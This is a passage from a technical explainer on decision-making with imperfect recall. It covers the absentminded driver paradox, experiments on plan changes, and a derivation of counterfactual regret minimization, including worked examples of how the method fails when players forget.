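Halpern answered that a driver reviews the plan only at the first visit, where it is still optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt this because, if the driver can infer from wanting to change the plan that this is the first intersection, the driver should also be able to infer something from being content with it.

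Several later writers argue that the driver can ignore the problem at the intersection. *The Absent-Minded Driver* on LessWrong asks why a driver should not just remember or recompute the best plan and carry it out. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), agrees that the driver evaluates strategies differently on the road but calls the danger of abandoning the plan "only apparent". As Milano and Perea summarize the argument, a driver on the road faces a different decision because the driver may already be past the first intersection and so unable to carry out a whole strategy.

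Milano and Perea reject the premise that the driver learns nothing on reaching an intersection, since it rules out having already left the highway at the first exit. They support thirder beliefs with a betting argument. Take a driver who exits with probability 1/3 and still believes at an intersection, as in the bar, that the chance of getting past the first exit is 2/3. Consider two bets:

| | Gets past the first exit | Leaves at the first exit |
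|---|---|---|
| Bet offered once, in the bar | +5 | −8 |
| Bet offered at every intersection | −3 each time | +7 |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

Each bet looks favorable when the driver accepts it, but together the bets always lose 1. Milano and Perea prove that drivers avoid all such sure losses if and only if, on reaching an intersection, they double the odds they assign to getting past the first exit. Here, that probability becomes 4/5.

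That is a good argument for thirder beliefs but not for an exit probability of 0.47. A driver who exits with probability 1/3 and has a credence of 4/5 at an intersection also avoids every trap of this kind, and earns more than one who exits with probability 0.47.

### Changing plans without absentmindedness

A plan can also stop looking optimal even when play never reaches the same information set twice. In match nature, the best plan was to stop after left, yet a player who saw left preferred to continue and guess "left".

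*Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli, 1997) analyzes a similar game. The player can take a sure 3 or enter a gamble. After entering, the player sees whether chance goes left or right, which are equally likely, and can stop with 2 or go on. A player who goes on forgets which way chance went and must guess it. A correct guess earns 5 if chance went left and 6 if it went right, and a wrong guess earns 0.

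The best plan is to enter, stop after left, go on after right and guess "right". Its average payoff is (2 + 6)/2 = 4. But a player who sees left would get 5 by going on and guessing "left", so the plan is not time-consistent. By the standard definition, a plan is time-consistent if the player never prefers a different plan for the rest of the game at any information set that play reaches.

The single-visit test gives a different result. If the later guess stays "right", going on after left earns 0, which is worse than stopping. Battigalli argues that it would stay "right". A player who reaches the guess has seen nothing unexpected, so they will believe that they followed the plan and that chance went right. If two partners made the moves, the one guessing would likewise infer from being asked to guess that chance went right.

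This reasoning underlies Battigalli's rule that a player who reconsiders cannot change what they will do at later information sets that the original plan would reach. Battigalli calls a plan constrained time-consistent if it passes the test under this rule. With perfect recall, this is equivalent to ordinary time consistency. Without perfect recall, every optimal plan still passes, but so do some inferior ones. In this game, one such plan is to enter, go on after left, stop after right and guess "left", which averages only 3.5.

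Piccione and Rubinstein also identify a kind of forgetting that does not cause the problem. If a player without absentmindedness always remembers what they learned about chance and forgets only their own choices, a strategy is time-consistent exactly when it is optimal. The player in the forgetting version of the small tree meets these conditions.

### What people do

Levati and colleagues tested whether people change their plans as Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation predicts. They showed 144 students in Jena, Germany, highway maps like the driver's, with various payoffs. For each map, a participant filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". The computer drew a ball at each intersection and put it back, so the number of "exit" balls was the participant's percentage chance of exiting there.

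In the planning stage, participants filled one urn for both intersections. In the action stage that followed, each map appeared twice among 144 decisions, and participants filled a new urn each time. There were so many maps, in four colors, that it was hard to remember whether one had appeared before. Unlike the driver, participants made the second decision even if they had exited at the first intersection, but in that case it didn't affect their pay.

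The action stage had four versions. In two of them, a participant's first decision on a map always applied to the first intersection. In the other two, the computer assigned the two decisions to the intersections at random, so even someone with a perfect memory could not know which intersection a decision was for. In one version of each kind, participants also guessed which intersection they were at and bet on the guess.

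One map had the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten. On this map the average exit probabilities were as follows.

| Version | Planning stage | Action stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, with guesses | 22% | 56% |
| Fixed order, no guesses | 23% | 47% |
| Random order, with guesses | 26% | 31% |
| Random order, no guesses | 20% | 24% |

The best plan is to exit 33% of the time, but a driver whose choice also applies to later visits settles on exiting 56% of the time. The last difference in the table is small enough that it could be due to chance.

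Levati and colleagues found a similar pattern using ten sets of payoffs for which theory predicts a conflict between plan and action. In all four versions of the experiment, participants exited more often in the action stage than in the planning stage for every set, and 35 of these 40 differences were significant at the 5% level. On average, the probability of continuing fell to 69% of its planned level in the fixed-order versions and to 85% in the random-order ones.

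The random-order versions are the better test because, when the order was fixed, participants knew that maps seen late in the session were more likely to be repeats. They could sensibly exit more often as the session went on, and they did. But planning always came before action, so even in the random-order versions some of the change may reflect practice or fatigue.

Levati and colleagues conclude that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were. In the random-order version, participants' guesses about which intersection they had reached were no better than a coin toss. Yet on the map with the driver's payoffs, they exited 25% of the time when they guessed "first" and 41% when they guessed "second". On another map, where the best plan was always to exit but continuing was better at the second intersection, the average probability of continuing rose from 2% in the planning stage to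 23% in the action stage.

Such a habit could explain why participants exited more often than they had planned on the driver's map. Someone who exits whenever they guess "second" will exit about half the time, well above the planned 20% to 26%. But it does not explain the whole pattern. On a map that paid 30 at the first exit, 50 at the second and 10 beyond, participants in the random-order version without guesses planned to exit 59% of the time but exited 70% of the time.

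## How does counterfactual regret minimization use perfect recall?

The absentminded driver has only one probability to choose, so a little algebra finds the best plan. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about $3 \times 10^{14}$ information sets, and each needs its own probabilities. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm for games of this kind, repeatedly plays a game against itself and adjusts the probabilities at each information set separately. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced CFR and proved that these separate adjustments lead to an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The proof assumes perfect recall.

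### Regret

Regret is how much more a player would have earned over past rounds with the best fixed strategy than with the strategies they used. Suppose two people each show a coin in every round, and the first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Over four rounds, the first person shows heads, tails, tails, heads, and the second shows tails, tails, heads, tails. The first person matches once and ends at −2. Always showing tails, the best fixed strategy, would have earned +2, so the regret is 4, or 1 per round.

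In general, let $\sigma_i^t$ be player $i$'s strategy in round $t$, $\sigma_{-i}^t$ the other players' strategies in that round, and $u_i$ player $i$'s expected payoff. The regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_i^T = \max_{\sigma_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}^t) - u_i(\sigma_i^t, \sigma_{-i}^t) \Big).$$

The comparison holds the other players' past strategies fixed, so it does not account for how they might have reacted. A learning method minimizes regret if the average regret $R_i^T/T$ falls to zero or below as the number of rounds $T$ grows, whatever the other players do.

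### Why low regret gives an equilibrium

Take a two-player zero-sum game, and let $u$ be player 1's payoff. Write $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$ for the players' average strategies, and suppose for now that an average strategy earns, against any opponent, the average of what the strategies in it would earn. The average regrets are then

$$\frac{R_1^T}{T} = \max_{\sigma_1} u(\sigma_1, \bar\sigma_2) - \frac1T\sum_t u(\sigma_1^t,\sigma_2^t), \qquad \frac{R_2^T}{T} = \frac1T\sum_t u(\sigma_1^t,\sigma_2^t) - \min_{\sigma_2} u(\bar\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

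When we add them, the payoffs from actual play cancel:

$$\frac{R_1^T + R_2^T}{T} = \max_{\sigma_1} u(\sigma_1, \bar\sigma_2) - \min_{\sigma_2} u(\bar\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

The first term on the right is the most player 1 could earn against $\bar\sigma_2$, and the second is the least player 1 can earn with $\bar\sigma_1$. The payoff when both use their average strategies lies between the two. If each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, the two terms differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, so neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching, and the average strategies form an approximate equilibrium. In games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker solution, according to *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018).

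The argument depends on averaging the strategies correctly. To see how this can go wrong, suppose the endings of the small tree have payoffs Ll = 3, Lr = 0, Rl = −10 and Rr = 0, and a player who remembers the first move uses L-ll in round 1 and R-rr in round 2. These strategies earn 3 and 0, an average of 1.5.

| | Probability of L | Probability of l after L | Probability of l after R | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
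| Round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1.75 |
| Average weighted by reach | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The plain average sometimes goes right and then chooses l, which neither original strategy would do. The weighted average counts each round's probabilities at an information set in proportion to how likely the player was to play toward that set in that round:

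$$\bar\sigma_i(a \mid I) = \frac{\sum_t \pi_i^t(I)\,\sigma_i^t(a \mid I)}{\sum_t \pi_i^t(I)}.$$

Here $\pi_i^t(I)$ is the player's own contribution to the probability of reaching $I$ in round $t$. Only round 1 reaches L, so only round 1 determines the move there. Likewise, only round 2 determines the move at R. This is the construction behind Kuhn's theorem, applied to a mixed strategy that picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and follows that round's strategy throughout.

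CFR's formula for the average strategy needs perfect recall, which makes the player's own contribution to the reach probability the same at every history in $I$. Waugh and colleagues note that the proof that CFR reaches an equilibrium depends on the average strategy earning the average payoff of the strategies from all iterations.

### Counterfactual value

CFR stores a regret for each action at each information set, because large games have far too many pure strategies to track a regret for each one. In Kuhn poker, each player has 12 such regrets, compared with 64 pure strategies. CFR uses counterfactual value to measure how good an action is at an information set.

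The counterfactual value of an information set $I$ is the player's expected payoff there, weighted by the chance that the opponents and chance lead to it:

$$v_i(\sigma, I) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h)\, u_i(\sigma \mid h),$$

where $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the reach probability of $h$ without player $i$'s own part, and $u_i(\sigma \mid h)$ is the expected payoff if play continues from $h$ under the strategies $\sigma$. The word "counterfactual" refers to the missing factor. The formula gives the player's own earlier actions probability 1, as if the player had deliberately played to reach $I$. Similarly, $v_i(\sigma, I, a)$ is the value if the player takes action $a$ at $I$ and follows $\sigma$ afterwards.

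Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker has checked the queen and faces a bet. After a check, player 2 always bets the king and bets the jack half the time, instead of the equilibrium's one third. The weights are 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 for the jack and 1/6 for the king. The counterfactual value of calling is 1/12 × 2 − 1/6 × 2 = −1/6, and the value of folding is −1/12 − 1/6 = −1/4. If player 1 currently calls a third of the time, the information set's value is −2/9.

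The counterfactual regret of an action in one round is its value minus the value of the information set under the player's current strategy. CFR adds these up over the rounds:

$$R^T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( v_i(\sigma^t, I, a) - v_i(\sigma^t, I) \Big).$$

In the example, calling has regret −1/6 + 2/9 = 1/18 and folding has regret −1/4 + 2/9 = −1/36, so Player 1 should have called more often.

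Player 1's probability of checking the queen at the start, 0.9 in our earlier examples, appears nowhere in this calculation. With perfect recall it cannot affect which action is better. The plays that pass through $I$ contribute

$$\sum_{h \in I} \pi_i(h)\,\pi_{-i}(h)\, u_i(\sigma \mid h)$$

to the player's real expected payoff. Since $\pi_i(h)$ is the same for every history in $I$, we can move it in front of the sum, and what remains is the counterfactual value. The real gain from always calling is 0.9 × 1/18 = 1/20, so the factor changes the size of the gain but not its sign. In the forgetting version, the player's own part is $p$ at L and $1-p$ at R. Leaving it out there would change how much each history counts, and could change which action looks better.

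Waugh and colleagues point out a related difficulty. With perfect recall, only one sequence of the player's own actions leads to each information set, so "playing to reach it" has a clear meaning. If two different actions at one information set lead to the same later set, as L and R do in the forgetting version, it is unclear which action the player should take to reach it.

Leaving out the player's own contribution to the reach probability also allows CFR to improve choices at information sets that the current strategy avoids. If player 1 always bet the queen, the decision after a check would not affect real payoffs, so a regret based on those payoffs would be zero for both actions. Calling is better than folding there, and its counterfactual regret would still be higher.

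### Regret matching

CFR turns the regrets at an information set into probabilities by regret matching, a rule that the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. The player takes each action with probability proportional to its positive regret:

$$\sigma^{T+1}(a \mid I) = \frac{R^{T,+}(I,a)}{\sum_b R^{T,+}(I,b)}, \qquad R^{T,+}(I,a) = \max\{R^T(I,a),\, 0\}.$$

If no action has positive regret, the player chooses uniformly at random. Otherwise, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret, so an action with regret 6 is twice as likely as one with regret 3, and an action with negative regret has probability zero.

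To see why this keeps regret low, add up the squares of the positive regrets at one information set. When a new round adds the regrets $r(a)$, the total grows by at most

$$2\sum_a R^{+}(I,a)\, r(a) + \sum_a r(a)^2.$$

The first sum, $\sum_a R^{+}(I,a)\,r(a)$, is zero. A strategy's value is the average value of its actions, so each round's regrets average to zero under that round's strategy, and regret matching plays each action with probability proportional to $R^{+}(I,a)$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs, and $|A|$ the largest number of actions at any of the player's information sets. Each $r(a)$ is at most $\Delta$ in absolute value, so the sum of the squared positive regrets grows by at most $\Delta^2|A|$ per round. After $T$ rounds, no regret exceeds $\Delta\sqrt{|A|\,T}$, so the average regret of every action is at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A|}/\sqrt{T}$.

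The limit on $r(a)$ also relies on perfect recall. With perfect recall, the weights $\pi_{-i}(h)$ in an information set add up to at most 1, because each is the probability that a player trying to reach the set arrives at $h$. In the forgetting version, L and R would each have weight 1, for a total of 2.

### Two rounds on the small tree

With the payoffs Ll = 3, Lr = 0, Rl = −10 and Rr = 0, a player who remembers the first move should play L and then l, which earns 3. The tree has no opponent and no chance moves, so every counterfactual weight is 1.

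In round 1 all regrets are zero, so the player chooses uniformly at every information set. The information set after L is worth 1.5 and the one after R is worth −5, so the start is worth (1.5 − 5)/2 = −1.75. The regret for L is 1.5 − (−1.75) = 3.25.

| Information set | Action | Value in round 1 | Regret in round 1 | Probability in round 2 | Regret in round 2 | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
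| Start | L | 1.5 | +3.25 | 1 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Start | R | −5 | −3.25 | 0 | −3 | −6.25 |
| After L | l | 3 | +1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| After L | r | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −3 | −4.5 |
| After R | l | −10 | −5 | 0 | −10 | −15 |
| After R | r | 0 | +5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Only one action at each information set has positive regret after round 1, so in round 2 the player follows L-lr, which is already optimal, and earns 3. Round 2 adds nothing to any positive regret, so the player keeps using L-lr. The regrets after R also change in round 2, even though the player no longer plays R.

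The overall regret after round 1 is 3 − (−1.75) = 4.75. Later rounds add none, so the average regret after $T$ rounds is $4.75/T$.

The average strategy improves more slowly than the current one. After two rounds it goes left with probability 3/4. It then chooses l with probability 5/6, because round 2 counts twice as much as round 1 at that information set. After R it chooses l with probability 1/2, because only round 1 contributes there. Its expected payoff is 3/4 × 5/6 × 3 − 1/4 × 1/2 × 10 = 0.625, the average of −1.75 and 3. After 100 rounds it earns about 2.95. In a game with an opponent, players need the average strategies because the current ones may never converge.

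### Why local regrets limit total regret

Regret matching controls the regret at each information set. What the players need is low regret in the whole game, where a better strategy might differ at many information sets at once. The central result of Zinkevich and colleagues connects the two. For a player with perfect recall,

$$R_i^T \le \sum_{I} \max_a R^{T,+}(I,a),$$

where the sum runs over all of the player's information sets. After round 1 in the example, the left side is 4.75 and the right side is 3.25 + 1.5 + 5 = 9.75.

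The proof works forward from an information set $I$. Let $F(I)$ be the player's regret, measured in counterfactual value, when they can change their choices at $I$ and at all of their information sets that can follow it. Let $N(I,a)$ be the set of the player's information sets that can come next after action $a$ at $I$.

The value of taking $a$ at $I$ splits into two parts. One comes from plays that end before the player moves again, and the other from plays that reach one of the sets in $N(I,a)$:

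$$v_i(\sigma, I, a) = (\text{endings without another move}) + \sum_{I' \in N(I,a)} v_i(\sigma, I').$$

This equation depends on perfect recall. The counterfactual value of $I'$ includes every history in $I'$, so the equation holds only if all of them passed through $I$ and then action $a$. Perfect recall guarantees this, because all histories in $I'$ share the same sequence of the player's own information sets and actions, which ends with $I$ and $a$.

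Now compare a different plan with what the player actually did. Changing only the action at $I$ to $a$, and keeping the later choices as they were, gains $R^T(I,a)$ over all rounds. Changing the later choices as well gains a further amount at each of the next sets, and with the best possible changes that amount is $F(I')$. The player can pick the best changes after each $I'$ separately, because with perfect recall no information set can come after two different sets in $N(I,a)$. Therefore

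$$F(I) = \max_a \Big( R^T(I,a) + \sum_{I' \in N(I,a)} F(I') \Big).$$

In the example after round 1, $F$ is 1.5 after L and 5 after R. At the start, going left gives 3.25 + 1.5 = 4.75 and going right gives −3.25 + 5 = 1.75. The overall regret is the larger value, 4.75.

To reach the inequality, we replace $R^T(I,a)$ by the largest positive regret at $I$, and we count the positive part of $F$ at all the sets that can follow $I$, not only those that follow the best action. Both changes can only make the right side larger:

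$$F^{+}(I) \le \max_a R^{T,+}(I,a) + \sum_{a}\sum_{I' \in N(I,a)} F^{+}(I').$$

We then apply the same inequality to each $F^{+}(I')$, to the sets after those, and so on until no sets remain. This ends because, with perfect recall, no information set can come after itself. Each set appears in the sum only once, since exactly one earlier set and action lead to it. If more than one such pair led to the same set, its regret would appear several times, or the sum would mix the regrets of histories with different pasts.

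If the player has several possible first information sets, as in Kuhn poker, which has one for each card, we can add a dummy set with a single action before them. That set has no regret. $F$ at the beginning of the game is then the player's overall regret, which completes the proof.

In *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games*, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2018) derive the exact formula for $F$ and use it to give a shorter proof of the inequality. They assume that a player's decision points form a tree, in which no decision point can follow two different actions, and note that this is equivalent to perfect recall.

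### How fast regret falls

Combining the inequality with the limit for regret matching gives

$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \le \frac{\Delta\, |\mathcal{I}_i| \sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ is the player's number of information sets. For player 1 in Kuhn poker, payoffs run from −2 to 2, so $\Delta = 4$, and there are six information sets with two actions each. The bound is about $33.9/\sqrt{T}$, which guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 after 11.5 million rounds.

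This is a worst-case figure, and Zinkevich and colleagues show how to improve it for poker. The counterfactual regret at a set where player 1 holds the queen cannot exceed $\Delta/3$ in one round, because the queen comes up only a third of the time. The sets for the three cards together therefore add as much to the bound as one full set. In Kuhn poker, this leaves two sets instead of six, one for the opening move and one for the response to a bet, and the number of rounds falls to 1.28 million. A larger deck does not slow the guaranteed rate of convergence, although each round takes longer to compute.

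The inequality also adds up regrets from information sets that no single pure strategy can reach together, such as those after L and those after R. Carminati and colleagues give a version that sums the positive regrets only over sets that one pure strategy can reach together. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, state a version for any particular alternative strategy, weighting each set's regret by the probability that the strategy plays the player's own actions leading to that set. In the small tree, this version bounds the regret for not having played L-lr by 3.25 + 1.5 = 4.75, which equals the actual regret.

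Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on an abstraction of heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a smaller version of the game that treats similar hands as the same. In each betting round they sorted hands into ten groups by strength, and players remembered their groups from earlier rounds, so the smaller game still had perfect recall. It had about 1.65 trillion histories. To save time, the program dealt one random set of cards per iteration instead of going through every deal, so it visited only 18,496 histories in each. After 2 billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, an ideal opponent within the smaller game could win only 0.0022 small bets per hand from the resulting strategy, compared with 0.75 from a player who always folds.

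Later versions of CFR are much faster in practice. The best known, CFR+, resets every negative regret to zero after each round. In the small tree, the action l after R has a total regret of −15 after two rounds, so under ordinary CFR it would need a long run of good results before the player tried it again, while under CFR+ the player could try it again after one. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) recounts that researchers used CFR+ to essentially solve heads-up limit Texas hold'em in 2015.

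CFR+ also updates the players one at a time, so that player 2 responds to the strategy player 1 has just adopted. This breaks the argument that low regret gives an equilibrium, because the two players' regrets now refer to different pairs of strategies and the payoffs from actual play no longer cancel. In a counterexample from Farina and colleagues, two players each choose 0 or 1, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if both choose 1. Both alternate between 0 and 1 each round. Player 1 measures regret against player 2's current choice, which always equals player 1's own, and player 2 measures it against player 1's next choice, which is always the opposite of player 2's own. Neither has any regret, but their average strategies, which each choose 1 half the time, are not an equilibrium. Player 1 could gain 1/4 by always choosing 1, and player 2 could gain 1/4 by always choosing 0.

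Burch and colleagues repaired the proof by adding a term to the bound on how far the average strategies are from equilibrium. The term depends on how much player 1's new strategy improves on the old one against the same opponent. In the counterexample, the new strategy is often worse. They proved that it is never worse with regret matching or the version of regret matching used in CFR+, so the original bound for CFR+ still holds in games with perfect recall.

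## What goes wrong with regret minimization when a player forgets?

The proof that CFR works relies on perfect recall at several steps. Suppose we merge L and R into one information set in the small tree, keeping the payoffs Ll = 3, Lr = 0, Rl = −10 and Rr = 0, so the player forgets the first move. The player can still earn 3 by choosing L and then l, but CFR never settles on that strategy.

### CFR on the forgetting tree

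The tree has no opponent and no chance moves, so L and R each have a counterfactual weight of 1. At the merged set, l has counterfactual value 3 − 10 = −7 and r has 0. These values don't depend on the player's first move, because counterfactual value leaves out the player's own part of the reach probability.

| Information set | Action | Value in round 1 | Regret in round 1 | Probability in round 2 | Regret in round 2 | Total regret |
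|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {∅} | L | 1.5 | +3.25 | 1 | 0 | 3.25 |
| {∅} | R | −5 | −3.25 | 0 | 0 | −3.25 |
| {L, R} | l | −7 | −3.5 | 0 | −7 | −10.5 |
| {L, R} | r | 0 | +3.5 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

From round 2 on, the player chooses L and then r, which earns 0. Each further round lowers the regret of l by 7 and leaves the other three regrets unchanged, so the strategy never changes. A different starting strategy would not help, because r beats l at the merged set in every round. CFR+ gets stuck in the same way, since l never gains positive regret.

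The positive local regrets add up to 3.25 + 3.5 = 6.75 after round 1 and stay there. The best fixed strategy earns 3 in every round, while the player earned −1.75 in round 1 and 0 in each later round. After $T$ rounds, the player's total regret is $4.75 + 3(T-1)$.

| Rounds | Sum of positive local regrets | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.75 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 7.75 |
| 10 | 6.75 | 31.75 |
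| 100 | 6.75 | 301.75 |

With perfect recall, the total regret cannot exceed the sum of the positive local regrets. Here the total regret exceeds that sum from round 2 on. The average regret at each information set still falls to zero, but the average regret in the whole game approaches 3.

Lanctot and colleagues make the same distinction for forgetful players in general. Regret matching keeps regret low at each information set whether or not the player has perfect recall, provided that no play visits a set twice. But they point out that without perfect recall, the inequality connecting these local regrets to regret in the whole game may fail, and if it does, the bound on total regret fails too.

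### When two actions lead to the same set

Both L and R lead to the merged set, so "playing to reach" it has no single meaning. The formula for counterfactual value gives each of them probability 1, so the value of −7 is the sum of the results of two plans that the player cannot follow at the same time.

Lanctot and colleagues show that the regret at a merged set is the sum of the regrets at the smaller sets that a perfect recall refinement would keep apart. Suppose the player chooses L and then r. In the remembering version, l would have a regret of +3 after L and −10 after R. The player would soon learn to choose l after L, and the −10 would affect only a set that the player avoids. Merging the sets gives l a regret of −7, so a loss the player would never suffer outweighs a gain available in every round.

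The proof breaks at the step that splits the value of an action into the values of the information sets that can come next. In round 1, L is worth 1.5, but the information set that follows it has a counterfactual value of −3.5, because that value also includes the −5 the player would get after R.

Forgetting an observation can cause the same problem. In match nature, the player sees which way chance went but has forgotten it by the time of the guess. CFR gives both histories at the guess a weight of 1/2, as if the player always continued. Guessing "left" is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = ½, and guessing "right" is worth −½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = −1, so the player learns to guess "left". Given that guess, the player should continue after left and stop after right, which averages 2.5. The best plan is to stop after left and guess "right" after right, which averages 3. CFR misses it because it still gives the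 left history a weight of 1/2, although a player following this plan never has to guess after left.

When a player is absentminded, a play can visit the same information set more than once, and Tewolde and colleagues ask whether "playing to reach" such a set would mean reaching it once or several times. Suppose we give each of the absentminded driver's two intersections a weight of 1. Exiting is then worth 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, for a total of 4. If the driver exits with probability $p$ on other visits, continuing is worth $1 + 3p$ at the first intersection and 1 at the second, for a total of $2 + 3p$. The two actions are equally good when $p = 2/3$. A driver who exits with that probability averages 1, the same as one who never exits, while the best plan averages 4/3.

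### Weighting by the player's actual reach

One repair is to include the player's own probability of reaching each history in the weights. If the player chooses L with probability $p$, then L gets weight $p$ and R gets weight $1-p$, so l is worth $3p - 10(1-p)$ at the merged set. These values define a causal decision theory equilibrium, in which the player considers changing one action at one visit and keeps the rest of the strategy fixed. Tewolde and colleagues apply regret matching to these values instead of CFR's. In effect, they treat each information set as a separate player, and all of these players receive the same payoff.

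This lets the player in the forgetting tree switch from r to l. L and r still have the higher regrets after round 1, so the player chooses both in round 2. But R now has weight 0, so l is worth 3 and r is worth 0. The regret of l rises from −1.75 to 1.25, and in round 3 the player chooses l with probability 5/12. By round 5 the player always chooses L and then l.

With other payoffs, the player can instead get stuck on a suboptimal strategy. Suppose Ll pays 1, Rr pays 2, the other two endings pay 0, and the player is using L-l. Changing only the first move to R leads to Rl, and changing only the second move to r leads to Lr, both of which pay 0. Neither change has positive regret, so the player keeps earning 1 although R-r earns 2. Regret matching reaches L-l whenever the player starts with probabilities above 2/3 for both L and l.

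CFR's own weights happen to work here. With a weight of 1 on each history, l is worth 1 and r is worth 2, so the player learns r and then R. In match nature, both methods end at 2.5 if the player starts by choosing uniformly.

| Game | Best strategy earns | CFR's weights lead to | Actual reach leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting tree, Ll = 3, Rl = −10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Forgetting tree, Ll = 1, Rr = 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2, depending on the start |
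| Match nature | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Absentminded driver | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

### The "no single improvement" property

In a single-player game with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal if, at every information set, including those the strategy avoids, the player cannot gain by changing only the action there. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the "no single improvement" property. It lets an algorithm work on one information set at a time without missing a better plan.

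The property holds because, with perfect recall, a player's beliefs at an information set do not depend on the player's own earlier choices. The player can therefore settle the last moves first and work backward. If the player uses L-ll in the remembering version with Ll = 1 and Rr = 2, changing l to r at {R} raises the payoff there from 0 to 2. After that change, switching from L to R at the start raises the payoff from 1 to 2, so two separate improvements lead to the best strategy.

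In the forgetting version, the player cannot choose a separate move after R, so changing l to r also changes what happens after L and lowers the payoff by 1. The player can improve only by changing both moves at once. Piccione and Rubinstein make the same point about their version of this tree, where the inferior strategy L-l passes the test.

The property can also fail when a player forgets what chance did. In match nature, the plan that averages 2.5 passes the test. Čermák and colleagues describe a similar game in which a strategy that is best at each set separately earns 2, while the best strategy earns $(5-\varepsilon)/2$, which is nearly 2.5 when $\varepsilon$ is small.

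The gap can be much larger. Tewolde and colleagues construct an example with an expected payoff of $16x^2(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the probability of choosing action l over action r. This is the payoff, for example, of an absentminded player who visits the same information set four times and earns 16 only for choosing l twice and then r twice. The best strategy is to choose l with probability 1/2 at every visit, which earns 1 on average. If the player starts at $x = 0.4$, a slightly higher $x$ would increase the payoff, so only l has positive regret and regret matching jumps to $x = 1$, where the player earns 0. Choosing r at a single visit would still earn 0, so the player never leaves. Gradient methods, which take small steps uphill, would reach the best strategy from the same region. Tewolde and colleagues also give an example in which gradient methods get stuck and regret matching does not,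 and one in which both fail.

Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) proved in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* that, with these weights and suitable starting regrets, the version of regret matching used in CFR+ comes within $\varepsilon$ of passing the single-change test after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$. Ordinary regret matching can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions, even when two partners with identical interests each move once. Such partners are equivalent to one player who forgets the first move. Both results concern only the single-change test, so they do not bound how far the resulting strategy is from the best one.

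### Deadlock against an opponent

Lanctot and colleagues found a two-player zero-sum game in which CFR stops making progress after two rounds. Chance picks one of four cases with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it is one of the first two or the last two, and can pass for a payoff of 0 or continue. Player 2 sees the exact case and can end the game or continue. If both continue, player 1 forgets which pair the case was in and chooses l or r.

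| Case | If player 2 ends the game, player 1 gets | If both continue, player 1 wins 1 with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-\xi$ | (player 2 learns to end the game) |
| 2 | $+\xi$ | l, and loses 1 with r |
| 3 | $+\xi$ | r, and loses 1 with l |
| 4 | $-\xi$ | (player 2 learns to end the game) |

Here $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1. In round 1 both players choose uniformly, and player 1's actions all look equally good. Player 2 learns to end the game in cases 1 and 4 and to continue in cases 2 and 3.

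In round 2, player 1 still chooses between l and r at random, which averages 0 in cases 2 and 3. Continuing gains nothing in those cases and loses $\xi$ in the others, so player 1 learns to pass with either pair. The counterfactual value of the last choice still weights cases 2 and 3 equally, so l and r remain equally good, and nothing changes from round 3 on.

Player 1 earns 0 in every round. Passing with the first pair, continuing with the second and then choosing r would earn $(1-\xi)/4$ against the same opponent, because player 1 would win 1 in case 3 and lose $\xi$ in case 4. With $\xi = 0.2$, player 1 gives up 0.2 per round forever. Continuing and favoring r help only when player 1 does both. Weighting by actual reach has the same problem, because once player 1 always passes, play never reaches the last choice and the regrets there stay at zero.

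The losses can also be arbitrarily large, even for a player with A-loss recall, who forgets only as a result of forgetting their own actions. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a game that amounts to the forgetting tree with an opponent's move in the middle. Player 1 chooses L or R. Player 2 sees the choice and either ends the game, winning 1, or continues. Player 1 then forgets the first move and chooses l or r. If the two moves match (Ll or Rr), nobody wins anything. Otherwise, player 1 loses $x$, which can be any number greater than 2.

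Player 1 can limit the loss to 1 by always playing L-l, and no strategy guarantees a smaller loss, because player 2 can always end the game. If CFR starts with uniform choices, however, L and R look equally good to player 1, as do l and r, so player 1 has no regret at either set and keeps choosing uniformly. The moves fail to match half the time, for an average loss of $x/2$. Since $x/2$ is more than 1, player 2 learns to continue every time. With $x = 100$, player 1 loses 50 per round instead of at most 1. The local regrets are zero in every round, but the total regret grows by almost 50 per round because L-l would lose nothing when player 2 continues.

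### Averages that earn less than their parts

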